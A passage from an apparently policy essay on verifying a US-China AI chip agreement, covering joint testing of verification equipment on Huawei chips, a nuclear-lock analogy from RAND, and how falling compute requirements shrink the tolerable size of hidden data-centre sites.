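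The allies cannot complete this work alone. Engineers need to test the equipment on Huawei's chips under realistic conditions, and Chinese experts need to examine any device that Beijing is supposed to trust. RAND draws a similar lesson from the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union on these locks, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

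Waiting could also make the checks harder. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. An agreement that can now tolerate hidden sites of up to 16,000 H100s could, after three years, tolerate only:

16,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 590

The argument for waiting therefore applies most strongly to the rental quota and much less to the joint trial, which would help develop the checks while the export controls stayed in place. China might refuse even a trial unless it expected something in return. Washington could announce in advance which test result would qualify China for the first 5,000 rented chips, and would not have to supply any if the equipment failed.
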